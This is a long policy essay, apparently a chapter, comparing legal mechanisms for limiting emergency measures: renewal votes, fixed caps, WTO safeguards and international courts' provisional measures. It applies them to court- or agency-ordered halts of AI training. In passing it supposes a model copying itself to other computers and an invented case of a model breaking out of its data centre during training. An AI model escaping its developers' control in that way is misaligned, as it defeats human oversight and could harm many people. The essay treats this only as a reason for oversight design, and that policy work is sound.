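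Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution is meant to prevent a repeat of the long state of emergency under apartheid. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time, first by a majority of its members and after that by at least 60% of them. Ackerman called this rising threshold a "genuine breakthrough" and the first rule of its kind in any constitution.

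He also saw its weakness, which is that the threshold rises only once. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in the 1999 election, and a 60% vote needs only 240, so the governing party could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes.

Other constitutions require large majorities for emergencies, but most set a fixed level. When Ackerman wrote, Hungary required a two-thirds vote before an emergency could take effect, and Germany required one to declare a state of defense. Kenya's 2010 constitution goes further than South Africa's. Under article 58, a declaration lasts up to 14 days, the first extension needs two-thirds of all members of the National Assembly, and every later extension needs three-quarters.

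On 15 March 2020, South Africa's government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002 instead of using section 37. A state of disaster lasts three months, and a minister can then extend it by a month at a time, as often as necessary, without a vote in parliament. The government kept it in force until 5 April 2022 and used it to impose one of the world's strictest lockdowns.

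Under section 37, the same period would have required one extension by ordinary majority and seven more by a 60% majority. The African National Congress had 230 seats by then, so it could have won the first vote alone, but it would have needed at least ten members of other parties for each of the other seven. Ackerman's rule should have made a difference in these conditions, but the votes never took place.

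Ministers may not have chosen the disaster law to avoid the Assembly, since governments write such laws with epidemics in mind. It also gave them less power in one respect, because it did not let them suspend anything in the bill of rights, and people could challenge the lockdown rules in court on that basis. But section 37 lists natural disasters and other public emergencies among its grounds, so it was at least a candidate. A demanding renewal rule is of little use if the government can impose much the same restriction under a law without one.

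The problem could easily arise with AI, because governments can already use older powers against it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. If Congress passed a law that allowed emergency halts but required a 70% vote to renew them after four months, an administration with 68% support could look for an older statute that let it continue the halt.

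A legislature can reduce this risk by attaching the renewal vote to the restriction instead of to the statute. The law could provide that no order under any statute may stop a training run for more than, say, 60 days without the required votes. Ackerman may have had something like this in mind, since according to Tribe and Gudridge he saw the passage of his statute as an occasion to review other laws and perhaps limit some of them. Covering every restriction this way would be hard, because officials can often make an activity impractical without forbidding it, for instance by delaying permits or cutting off supplies.

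### Whether to have an emergency law at all

Cole and Ackerman also disagree about the powers themselves. Cole thinks it is wrong to lock up people who pose no danger in order to calm everyone else, whatever majority approves it. Of the roughly 5,000 people detained after September 11, prosecutors had charged three with a terrorism-related crime and won one conviction, which was already in doubt. Ackerman's timetable of votes would not have helped most of these people, because anyone detained in the first few days would go free after 45 to 60 days, before the legislature held a 60% vote. Cole would rather rely on judges who can demand evidence in each case.

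In *This Is Not a War*, a response to his critics, Ackerman (2004) doubts that courts are a sufficient check. Judges may protect individual detainees, but they will not stop a president from calling the struggle a war, and during the Vietnam War the US Supreme Court refused every case that challenged the war's legality. A president who can treat an attack only as a crime or as a war will usually choose war, which has no clear end. A state of emergency would give the president a third choice that does end.

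Ackerman (2004) says that Cole has misread him on the morality of detention. Prosecutors would have to state their grounds to a judge soon after each arrest, and anyone the police held arbitrarily could claim punitive damages. Detention is also meant to prevent a second attack, which he thinks is most likely soon after the first, because competent terrorists will have planned several attacks before security tightens.

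Ackerman then asks readers to imagine that a killer virus has escaped from a laboratory in New Mexico. No test can detect it for sixty days, each neighbor of the laboratory is very unlikely to have it, and one infected person could start an epidemic. Most people would accept a sixty-day quarantine, with decent treatment and compensation. He thinks low-probability terrorism suspects are in the same moral position, provided that detaining them reduces the risk. Judging by Cole's figures, it may not. In any case, the example is a defense of only the first two months of an emergency, and it does not answer Cole's objection about the 21 members.

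Oren Gross, another legal scholar, would avoid writing emergency powers into law at all. In a 2003 article, he argued that officials who believe they must break the law in a crisis should do so openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to ratify their actions. If the public refused, the officials could face legal liability. Ackerman discusses this proposal along with a similar one by Mark Tushnet. The idea has roots in Justice Robert Jackson's 1944 Supreme Court dissent. Jackson feared that a ruling in favor of the army's expulsion of Japanese Americans from their homes would do more lasting harm than the expulsion itself, because later governments could rely on the ruling. Officials who admit they are acting illegally leave no precedent or statute for their successors to use.

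Gross's scheme resembles a confirmation vote, except that the official has broken the law and may be ruined if the vote is lost. That risk should discourage officials from acting on a hunch. Ackerman worries that after a terrorist attack, officials who have made a virtue of breaking the law will have every incentive to keep the public frightened, so that ratification comes easily and the lawlessness continues. Gross's scheme sets no deadline for a vote and does not raise the required majority over time.

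It also seems a poor fit for a halt to AI training. Police can hold a suspect unlawfully at least until a judge intervenes, but an agency head who orders a halt without legal authority depends on the companies to obey, and their lawyers would quickly tell them that they don't have to.

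## The case for a maximum duration that no vote can extend

In a serious emergency the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator, but only for six months. Nobody could extend the term, and a dictator who finished early usually resigned early. The limit held for about three centuries. Then Sulla, in 82 BC, and later Julius Caesar took the office after marching on Rome with armies that anyone enforcing the limit would have had to defeat. Sulla's dictatorship had no end date, and Caesar took the title for ten years and then for life.

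Poland's 1997 constitution sets a fixed cap on how long a state of emergency can last. The president can declare one for up to 90 days, and the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, can agree to extend it once, by up to 60 days. After 150 days it has to end, even if every member of the Sejm would vote to keep it.

### What a cap offers

The main attraction of a cap is that it ends an emergency even if no legislator speaks against it. Escalating supermajority requirements end one only if enough legislators come to doubt it, and Tribe and Gudridge feared that doubters would keep quiet.

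A cap also prevents a minority from bargaining with its renewal votes once the time is up, because no renewal is possible. A company under a halt with a 180-day cap can calculate the most that its idle computers and staff will cost, and perhaps arrange a loan. If the agency could renew the halt every 60 days without limit, the company could only guess at that cost.

The same certainty helps a company that wants to resist. If investigators need its computer logs, it may be able to stall them until day 180.

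Ackerman's more basic objection is that a rule like Poland's ends the emergency whatever the facts are, and so invites lawlessness. Even if everyone knows on day 150 that the terrorists are still at large, the next day the police lose the powers they were using to find them, and no majority can renew those powers. Officials who believe lives are at stake may well carry on illegally, and they will find the next limit easier to ignore.

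Defenders of a cap can reply that it blocks only the fast procedure. If the danger is still there on day 150, parliament can pass an ordinary law, with the usual committees and debates. Poland did this in 2021. In September it declared an emergency along its border with Belarus, which it accused of pushing migrants across, and kept journalists and aid workers out of the area. The declaration ran for 30 days and the Sejm added 60. By late November the government still wanted the area closed, but it had used its only extension. Parliament amended an ordinary law on border protection, and a new ban under that law began on 1 December, as the emergency ended. The new ban lasted another seven months, so the cap hardly shortened the restriction even though the government complied with it.

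### How the WTO limits safeguards

The most elaborate caps are in international trade law. A safeguard temporarily limits imports of a product to protect a domestic industry from a sudden surge. A government can use one even if the foreign exporters have done nothing unfair, so the rules impose various burdens on governments that do.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which binds all members, sets out the ordinary procedure in Articles 2 to 4. A government has to investigate, give importers and exporters a chance to respond, and publish a report. It can restrict imports only if it finds that rising imports have caused or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers. A threat counts only if the injury is clearly imminent.

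Article 6 provides a faster route for cases in which delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. On a preliminary finding of clear evidence, the government can impose a provisional safeguard at once. This should take the form of a higher tariff, so that the government can refund the money if the full investigation finds no injury. Afterwards the clock runs like this:

| Time since the restriction began | What the Agreement requires |
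|---|---|
| 200 days | A provisional safeguard ends. To continue, the government needs the findings of a full investigation |
| At regular intervals | The government loosens the safeguard, if it expects to keep it for more than a year |
| Halfway, at the latest | The government reviews any safeguard of more than three years, and withdraws it or loosens it faster if appropriate |
| 4 years | The safeguard ends, unless national authorities find that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting |
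| 8 years | The safeguard ends in any case (10 years for a developing country) |
| 16 years | The earliest date for a new safeguard on the same product, if the first one ran for eight years |

The 200 days count toward both the four-year and eight-year limits, so a government gains no extra time by starting early. An extended safeguard may not be stricter than it was at the end of the first period.

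The importing country's own authorities decide whether to extend, without any vote. Other members can bring a legal challenge. The Agreement makes it expensive for a government to take the full eight years every time.

Under Article 8, a government that imposes or extends a safeguard should try to offer the affected exporting countries compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits of about the same value. They must wait three years to do so if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard complies with the Agreement. A government can therefore keep such a safeguard for three years without facing retaliation, but extending it to eight years exposes the government to up to five years of possible retaliation.

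The restart rule in Article 7 adds another limit. After a safeguard ends, the government cannot impose a new one on the same product for as long as the old one lasted, or for two years, whichever is longer. After eight years of protection, for example, it must wait another eight. In the long run, a government can therefore have a safeguard in force for at most about half the time. Safeguards of 180 days or less can return a year after they began, unless the government has used more than two of them on that product in the previous five years. Developing countries wait half as long, again with a two-year minimum, so they can have a safeguard in force for up to two-thirds of the time, with ten years on and five off.

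The legal commentary *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT* describes the duration rules as incentives to keep safeguards short. The rules serve some of the same purpose as renewal votes, but they test how much a government wants a measure rather than how many people support it. A government with 95% support still has to give something up to keep the measure, and one with 51% can keep a measure it badly needs without the consent of a hostile minority. This avoids Cole's objection to small blocking minorities.

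An AI law could borrow the idea. The agency might owe halted companies nothing for the first month and then a daily sum that kept rising, to give it a reason to drop a weak case quickly. But the sums owed to the largest developers would be enormous, and a company that had fallen behind its rivals might welcome the money.

### Two steel safeguards

The threat of retaliation can end a safeguard long before any cap does. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel, planning to keep them for three years. The European Union and other exporters challenged them at the WTO and won a final ruling in November 2003. Because the tariffs broke the Agreement, the three-year grace period on retaliation did not apply, and the EU had already listed about $2.2 billion of American exports to retaliate against. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December,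 more than a year early. He said they had achieved their purpose, but the timing suggests that the threat mattered at least as much.

Some safeguards end before the cap even without such a threat. A US safeguard on washing machines began in February 2018, was extended once, and ended in 2023 after five years.

Europe's own steel safeguard did run to the limit. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes its history. Imports of the steel products it covered had grown by 71% in five years. In March 2018 the United States put new tariffs on steel, and the Commission feared that steel meant for America would come to Europe instead. It imposed a provisional safeguard on 18 July 2018 and made it definitive on 1 February 2019, just inside the 200-day limit. Importers paid an extra duty of 25% only on quantities above a fixed quota for each product.

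The Commission planned to keep the safeguard for three years. In 2021 it added three more, although steel prices were exceptionally high and buyers were having trouble getting deliveries. It judged that these conditions were temporary, and prices later fell. In 2024 it extended the safeguard again, to the eight-year limit.

The duty to loosen the safeguard turned out to be weak, because the Agreement sets no minimum pace. Quotas grew every year, as the Agreement requires, but demand for steel fell from late 2022, and the Commission thought that larger quotas in a shrinking market were hurting European producers. It slowed the growth of the quotas to 0.1%.

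The cap held, and the European Commission treated 30 June 2026 as a date it could not move, even though it thought the danger was growing. European steelmakers used only 67% of their capacity in 2024 and had lost about 30,000 jobs since 2018. This was close to the situation that worries Ackerman, in which a measure has to end while the people responsible for it think it more necessary than ever.

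They replaced it with a much stricter measure. The Commission promised a new trade measure in March 2025 and proposed one in October. The resulting *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has applied since 1 July 2026, the day after the safeguard expired. The yearly quota is now 18.3 million tonnes, about 47% less than before, and the duty on imports above the quota is 50% instead of 25%.

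The EU steel regulation also has no end date. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *EU Steel Overcapacity Regulation* (2026) calls it a "new permanent instrument". The Commission has to evaluate it by June 2029 and every three years after that, but nothing happens automatically if the evaluation is bad. The Commission can also adjust the total quota within limits. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, this power renews itself every five years unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

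If the new measure were legally a safeguard, the restart rule would have made the EU wait until about 2034 to introduce it. But the Agreement's rules do not cover measures taken under other parts of the GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods (Article 11). The new regulation refers to agreements under Article XXVIII of that treaty, which lets a country renegotiate its tariff promises, normally in return for compensation. The European Commission's web page *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries* nevertheless describes the replacement as a "new safeguard measure".

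Even so, the cap changed who made the decision. The Commission had imposed and extended the safeguard by its own regulations, but the replacement needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission also had to ask for views, and of the 373 people and organizations that answered its questionnaire, about 75% wanted a new measure and 18.5% opposed one. Many respondents were steel producers, so this is poor evidence of what Europeans in general thought, but steel buyers at least had a chance to object before the restriction became permanent.

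### The American tariff that ended after 150 days

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on many imports to stop dollars from flowing abroad and to push other countries to negotiate over exchange rates. He ended it after 127 days, when those countries agreed to a devaluation of the dollar. Importers had sued, and Nixon asked Congress for clearer authority. Congress then passed Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) notes that these terms are close to those of Nixon's surcharge.

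Only an Act of Congress can extend Section 122's 150-day limit, and the section provides no fast procedure for passing one. The limit is therefore a cap for the president, though not for Congress, since a legislature can always pass a new law to change a limit it wrote itself.

No president used Section 122 for half a century. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize tariffs, which removed the legal basis for President Trump's largest ones. He announced a 10% tariff under Section 122 the same day.

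Section 122 requires a "large and serious" deficit in the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Trump relied largely on the trade deficit, the gap between imports and exports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress instead meant pressure on the dollar and the government's gold reserves under the old system of fixed exchange rates. Two small businesses and 24 states sued on similar grounds.

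On 7 May the US Court of International Trade agreed with them, by two votes to one, that the tariff was illegal, but it granted relief only to the two businesses and the state of Washington. The government appealed, and the appeals court paused even that relief within days. On 11 June it let the government keep collecting the tariff while the case continued, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026).

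One drawback of short caps, which their supporters tend to overlook, is that a 150-day restriction can easily expire before the courts rule on it. The Cato Institute expected this to happen with the 150-day tariffs, and thought the administration did too. The government can refund tariffs if it loses in court, but compensating a company for an unlawful halt of AI training would not restore the lost months.

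Congress did not extend the tariff. A week before the deadline, BNN Bloomberg's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild tariff wall* (2026) explained that legislators were unlikely to do so before the November midterm elections, with voters already unhappy about prices. Because the tariff's duration was capped, legislators could let it expire on 24 July without having to vote against it. If the law had required a confirmation vote, every member would have had to take a public position on the tariff in the spring.

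The tariff expired on time, as the cap required. But on 23 July the administration had already announced new tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies. It used Section 301 of the same Act, which allows tariffs against countries that engage in unfair trade practices. The official reason was now that these economies had failed to ban goods made with forced labor. People's Daily Online's *New U.S. tariffs under Section 301 investigations are misguided* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese party newspaper, puts the coverage at 99.4% of American imports.

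The Congressional Research Service reported in April that the administration meant to use the 150 days allowed under Section 122 to carry out the investigations that its other tariff powers require. Section 301 has no 150-day limit. Its tariffs lapse after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks for them to continue, which also starts a review. Many of the Section 301 tariffs that Trump imposed on China in his first term are still in force, according to Axios' *Trump signals new tariffs plan. Here's how Section 122 works*.

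Axios also pointed out that the president could in theory let the Section 122 tariff lapse, declare another balance-of-payments problem and start a new 150 days. Section 122 has no rule on restarts like the WTO's. Trump did not need to test whether the courts would allow this, because he could impose longer-lasting tariffs under Section 301.

### What a cap achieves when another power is available

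In the Polish, European and American cases, the government obeyed the cap and had a similar restriction ready when the old one ended. Ackerman predicted lawlessness, but these governments found it easier to switch to another law than to break the cap. He might answer that they could do this only because other laws were available, and that a cap with no way around it would have been a harder test of their obedience.

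Some caps did more than others, though, depending on how hard it was to get the next power. The Polish government needed a new law from parliament. In the EU the switch took about 15 months and required the consent of two other institutions. In both cases the cap worked rather like a delayed confirmation vote, since the restriction could not continue until a legislature had approved it in some form. The Trump administration needed no one else's consent, because it already had powers under Section 301. It had to carry out investigations and give a new reason, and it did both within 150 days.

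A new reason has some value because courts can examine it and the countries affected may be able to respond to it. A country accused of letting in goods made with forced labor could in principle ban them and ask for relief, but it could do much less about America's balance of payments. Still, when nearly all the same imports face about the same tariff the next day, the new reason probably made little difference to the decision.

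A government can also avoid the cap by using a different power from the start. When the United States restricted steel imports again in 2018, 15 years after Bush had to lift his tariffs, it used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law instead of a safeguard. Section 232 concerns national security and sets no maximum duration. Seven years later the new tariffs were still in force, and the rate had risen to 50%.

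Caps may make some restrictions last longer. The EU could not extend its steel safeguard beyond eight years, so it passed a law with no end date. It might have done so anyway, because it expected the world's surplus steelmaking capacity to grow from 602 million tonnes in 2024 to 721 million by 2027. Still, a government that would have accepted two more years will sometimes choose a permanent restriction if the only alternative is none.

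Negotiators knew about substitution when they wrote the safeguards rules. Governments had often avoided the earlier rules by pressing an exporting country to limit its own sales "voluntarily". Article 11 bans such deals. It gave members about four years to phase out the old ones, with one exception each until the end of 1999, which the EU used for Japanese cars. The ban dealt with the substitute that governments were using at the time, but they could still turn to other parts of the GATT, as the EU does in its new steel regulation.

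A law that capped AI training halts at 180 days would have the same problem. Banning a second order "for the same reason" would not help much, because officials could give a different reason, as the American government did when it moved from the balance of payments to forced labor. The cap, like a renewal vote, would have to apply to the restriction itself, whichever statute officials used, and count all the days a training run had been halted.

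Such a cap would be much harder to evade, but Ackerman's objection would then apply in full. If the danger remained on day 181, the government could ask the legislature for a new law, let training resume, or break the existing law. The cap is therefore safest in a country whose legislature can pass an ordinary law within 180 days. It would be riskier in a treaty among many states, because amending the treaty could take years.

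## The case for a standstill order that lasts until an investigation ends

A fixed cap can end a halt on day 180 before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, and a vote on day 74 may also come too early. A standstill order ends when a court or an investigator has reached a finding. If the investigators clear the model after three weeks, training can resume then. If they find that it was copying itself to other computers, a permanent decision can follow without a gap in which the company resumes training.

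The main reason for a standstill order is that the final decision may otherwise come too late to matter. If a court rules after two years that a company should never have trained a model, it can fine the company but cannot recover the copies of the model already in circulation. If an order stops the training and the court later rules for the company, the company can resume from its last saved point. The lost time and money are serious, but the company can at least be repaid the money.

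A judge can also keep a halt in place without a coalition, so no legislator can demand favors in return for a renewal vote, and the halt doesn't end because ten members were absent. Stalling the investigators, which might help a company if the halt had a time cap, would only keep its own computers idle for longer. The drawback is that the investigators have little reason to hurry.

International courts call these orders provisional measures. The courts' record with them is a useful guide to AI halts because the courts cannot force governments to obey, and an international AI agency would be in much the same position.

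### The five tests at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague decides disputes between states. Article 41 of its Statute lets it indicate measures to preserve the rights of either side until it gives judgment. A request takes priority over the court's other work, and the court normally grants one only if it passes five tests:

1. **Prima facie jurisdiction.** Both states must appear, at first sight, to have accepted the court's authority over the dispute. In May 2025 the court refused Sudan's request for measures against the United Arab Emirates because the Emirates had opted out of the relevant clause of the Genocide Convention. It then removed the whole case from its list.
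2. **Plausible rights.** The state must show that it plausibly has the rights it wants to protect. In September 2025 Equatorial Guinea failed to show this for a Paris mansion that French courts had confiscated.
3. **A link.** The measures must protect those particular rights.
4. **Irreparable harm.** The harm must be of a kind that a later judgment could not put right.
5. **Urgency.** There must be a real and imminent risk that the harm will happen before the final judgment.

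The second test is easy to misread. Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it ordered measures against Israel in January 2024, later explained that it had found only that Palestinians plausibly had a right to protection from genocide. Many people thought it had found a plausible case of genocide. People would probably misread an order halting a training run in the same way, and investors might well treat it as a verdict on the model.

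Two refusals show how strict the last two tests can be. In 1991 Finland asked the court to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would block tall oil rigs from leaving the Baltic. The court refused because the bridge would not obstruct anything before the end of 1994, and the court expected to decide the case by then. In 2006 Argentina asked the court to suspend Uruguay's construction of two pulp mills on a river the two countries share. The court was not persuaded that building the mills would itself do irreparable harm, and noted that Uruguay was building at its own risk, since it might have to take them down.

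Oddly, the urgency test lets a slower court grant more halts, because far more dangers will arrive before a judgment that is five years away than before one that is five months away.

The court can change or withdraw an order at any time before judgment if the situation has changed. In the Gaza case, it added to its January 2024 order in March and again in May as conditions got worse.

### How the court's orders became binding

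For decades it was unclear whether states had to obey the court's orders. The word "indicate" in Article 41 sounds like advice, and in 1973 France went ahead with nuclear tests in the Pacific after the court had told it to avoid any that dropped fallout on Australia.

The court settled the question in the LaGrand case. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate. It executed Karl LaGrand in February 1999 and planned to execute his brother Walter on 3 March. Germany applied to the court on the evening of 2 March. Within about a day, and without a hearing, the judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

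In June 2001 the ICJ ruled that its orders are binding and that the United States had broken this one. It reasoned that the power to issue such orders exists so that the court can decide disputes properly, which it can't do if one side may destroy the thing in dispute before the court rules. The same reasoning would apply just as well to an investigation of an AI developer that could delete the model or its logs.

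### The law of the sea tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) never had this problem, because Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to comply promptly with its provisional measures. The article also allows measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, so a state does not have to show that it would be harmed itself. An AI treaty would need a similar provision, because an escaped model could harm countries that were not party to the case.

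Many disputes under the Convention go to an arbitral panel that the two sides must first set up, which can take months. Article 290(5) allows ITLOS to order measures in the meantime if the two governments cannot agree within two weeks on another court to hear the request. The future panel must appear to have jurisdiction, and the matter must be too urgent to wait. Once the panel exists, it can confirm, change or cancel the order.

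This second look led to an order being cancelled in a dispute over southern bluefin tuna. In August 1999, 28 days after Australia and New Zealand asked, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) told them and Japan to keep to their last agreed catch limits, which in practice stopped Japan's extra "experimental" fishing. The judges admitted that they could not settle the scientific argument over the state of the stock, but thought the governments should act with "prudence and caution". A year later the arbitral panel decided that it had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order, so nobody ever ruled on the science. Supporters of AI halts can cite the ITLOS order as a precedent for acting under scientific uncertainty, but opponents can point out that Japan gave up the fishing for a case that the panel could not hear.

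The MOX Plant case shows how hard it can be to prove urgency over such a short gap. Britain planned to start up a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, around 20 December 2001. Ireland argued that the plant would begin to discharge radioactive material as soon as it received plutonium, and that this would be irreversible. Britain promised that the plant would cause no extra shipments of nuclear material by sea for several months. On 3 December ITLOS declined to stop the start-up and ordered the two governments to exchange information and cooperate on preventing pollution. It considered only the short time before the panel would exist, and few dangers are urgent by that test.

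### Orders that stop part of the work

In 2003 Malaysia asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Singapore from reclaiming land in the narrow strait between the two countries, saying the work was altering currents and damaging fisheries. The tribunal let the work continue, but told Singapore not to do it in ways that might cause irreparable harm. It also told the two governments to appoint a group of independent experts, who had one year to study the effects and propose remedies. The experts had to give an interim report on one disputed area as soon as possible.

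The experts reported in November 2004, about a month late, and Malaysia and Singapore settled the following April. Singapore changed the design of one shoreline and compensated Malaysian fishermen. This is probably the best precedent for a standstill order on AI, because the judges set a question that experts could answer and a deadline. An order that lasts until someone proves a model safe might never end. Both governments had also agreed on the experts, so neither could easily dismiss the report.

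Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire disagreed over their sea boundary, and Ghana had already licensed companies to drill for oil in the disputed area. In April 2015 a special chamber of ITLOS barred all new drilling there but let work continue on wells the companies had already drilled. Suspending that work would have cost Ghana and the companies a great deal, and abandoned equipment might have deteriorated and polluted the sea. The chamber barred new drilling because money could not restore the seabed afterwards.

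The chamber also treated a country's loss of information as potentially irreparable, and ordered Ghana to keep unpublished survey data from being used against Côte d'Ivoire. One reason to stop a suspect AI training run early is that the developer learns things from it, such as which methods work at large scale, that it cannot unlearn if it later loses the case.

In September 2017 the chamber drew a boundary close to the one Ghana had wanted. By then the ban on new drilling had lasted 29 months, and it had mostly covered waters that turned out to be Ghana's. Nobody had to compensate Ghana for the delay.

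### Speed, duration and compliance

| Dispute | What the court ordered | Request to order | Order to final result | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand, 1999 | The US must try to prevent an execution | 1 day | 2.3 years | No |
| MOX Plant, 2001 | Britain and Ireland must cooperate | 24 days | 6.5 years, without a ruling | Broadly |
| Land Reclamation, 2003 | Singapore must avoid irreparable harm; experts must report | 33 days | 1.9 years, by settlement | Yes |
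| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, 2011 | Both must keep personnel out of a disputed wetland | 110 days | 4.8 years | No |
| Arctic Sunrise, 2013 | Russia must release a ship and its crew | 32 days | 1.7 years | No |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, 2015 | No new drilling | 57 days | 2.4 years | Yes |
| Ukraine v. Russia, 2022 | Russia must suspend its invasion | 18 days | No ruling after four years | No |

Courts can evidently issue these orders in weeks, and in LaGrand in a day, but the orders then last for years. The table can't be used to estimate a general rate of compliance, because it covers well-known disputes and defiance helps make a dispute well known. Perhaps more informatively, in all three cases where the order was obeyed, both governments took part and the judges let the main activity continue in some form.

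In the Arctic Sunrise case, Russia seized a Greenpeace ship during a protest at an oil platform and arrested the 30 people aboard. The Netherlands, whose flag the ship flew, asked ITLOS to order their release. Russia refused to take part in the proceedings. In November 2013 ITLOS ordered it to let the ship and everyone aboard leave once the Netherlands had posted a guarantee of €3.6 million. The people left Russia only after a Russian amnesty in late December, and Russia kept the ship until June 2014. The arbitral panel later found that Russia had broken the order, and in 2019 Russia agreed to pay €2.7 million. A government that breaks an order can therefore have to pay years later, but that would do little to remedy the harm if it had let a dangerous training run continue.

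A party can also obey a standstill order at first and break it later. Nicaragua kept to the ICJ's 2011 order for a while, but in 2013 satellite images showed two new channels through the wetland. The court then ordered Nicaragua to fill in a trench within two weeks. Satellite images would not reveal a training run, so AI inspectors would need meters on the computers or people in the data centre.

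A more recent order also failed. On 1 May 2025, 56 days after Guyana's request, the ICJ ordered Venezuela not to hold elections for the large part of Guyana that it claims, but Venezuela held them on 25 May.

### Keeping an interim order from becoming permanent

A halt of 4.8 years would be longer than the time from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2026. Few developers could wait that long, and a judgment in their favor might then be worthless. The power to modify an order does not help much, because the order continues unless someone asks for a modification and shows that the situation has changed. In 2013 Costa Rica and Nicaragua each asked the ICJ to modify its 2011 order, and in July the court refused both requests.

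One common safeguard is a duty to report. In January 2020 the ICJ ordered Myanmar to protect its Rohingya minority from genocide, and to report on its compliance after four months and then every six months until the final judgment. About a dozen reports had come due by the time the court first heard full arguments in January 2026. But a halted company would want to know whether the order is still needed, which the reports don't cover.

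A deadline for the investigators, as in Land Reclamation, deals with the delay more directly, although the law would still have to say what happens if their findings are late. Periodic review would also help. The court could have to decide afresh every few months whether to continue the order, and the agency, not the company, would have to show that the reasons for it still hold. This would work like a sunset clause, with judges instead of politicians deciding on renewal. It makes the design less simple, but that seems worth it because investigators who have learned nothing in three months should find it hard to justify more time to a judge.

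American courts instead require more proof to keep a restriction in place for longer. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if serious harm would occur before they could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause, and for longer only if the other side agrees. After that, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. This requires a hearing and a showing that the plaintiff will probably win, which is much harder than showing a plausible right, as the ICJ requires. The plaintiff must usually also post security to pay the other side if the restriction turns out to have been wrong.

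The two stages resemble Ackerman's timetable, except that a longer halt requires stronger evidence instead of more votes. A weak case is enough to stop an activity for two weeks, but a year requires a strong one. No blocking minority can end the halt, so Cole's main objection to Ackerman does not apply.

American judges also count delay against a party seeking an emergency order. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes an attempt by Elon Musk's company xAI to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. xAI asked for a restraining order on 29 July 2026, three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused within two days. On 4 September the court also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm.

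### The lawsuits against AI companies in 2026

The closest thing to a request for a standstill order on AI training is a motion filed in Florida. On 28 September 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He relies partly on what OpenAI's leaders have said about slowing down, and argues that they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The halt would last until additional safety measures are in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*), so it would have no fixed end date.

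Florida might have trouble meeting a test like the ICJ's third one. Its lawsuit began in June as a complaint that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. The motion also requests an order to keep children off ChatGPT, which would protect them directly. A ban on developing new models is less closely connected to the original complaint, though Florida can point to the hacking incidents it has since added.

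The judge had not ruled by 13 November, 46 days after the motion, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In the meantime OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It made this promise to the press and can decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough. The promise may still make an order seem less urgent, as Britain's did in the MOX case, though Britain gave its promise to a tribunal, which put it on record.

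On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July incident at OpenAI and then quotes the companies' own leaders on the risk of catastrophe. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

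EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the court order the nonprofits want. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into stronger ones.

This order would freeze AI at its level on a particular day, as a standstill would, but it would come as the final remedy in the case and would not depend on an investigation. Claims Journal, Swenson and EconoTimes mention no request for interim relief, which in California normally requires a separate application. Without an interim order, the companies can keep training until the court decides. By then they may have built the systems that the groups want to prevent, and a freeze at the level of November 2026 would mean withdrawing products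 that people already use.

The groups could still apply for a temporary restraining order. A California judge who grants one without notice must normally hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. The companies would probably reply that the groups had known about the July incident for months, and that a freeze would cost billions of dollars, far more than four nonprofits could post as security.

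### Testing a suspected training run

In the invented case, a model has broken out of its data centre during training. Suppose the agency head asks a court for a halt instead of ordering one alone.

Jurisdiction is simple if a national law provides for such orders. Internationally, it would be the hardest test to meet, because the ICJ hears only cases between states and needs the consent of both, and no AI treaty supplies that consent. The case could end there, as Sudan's did, however great the danger.

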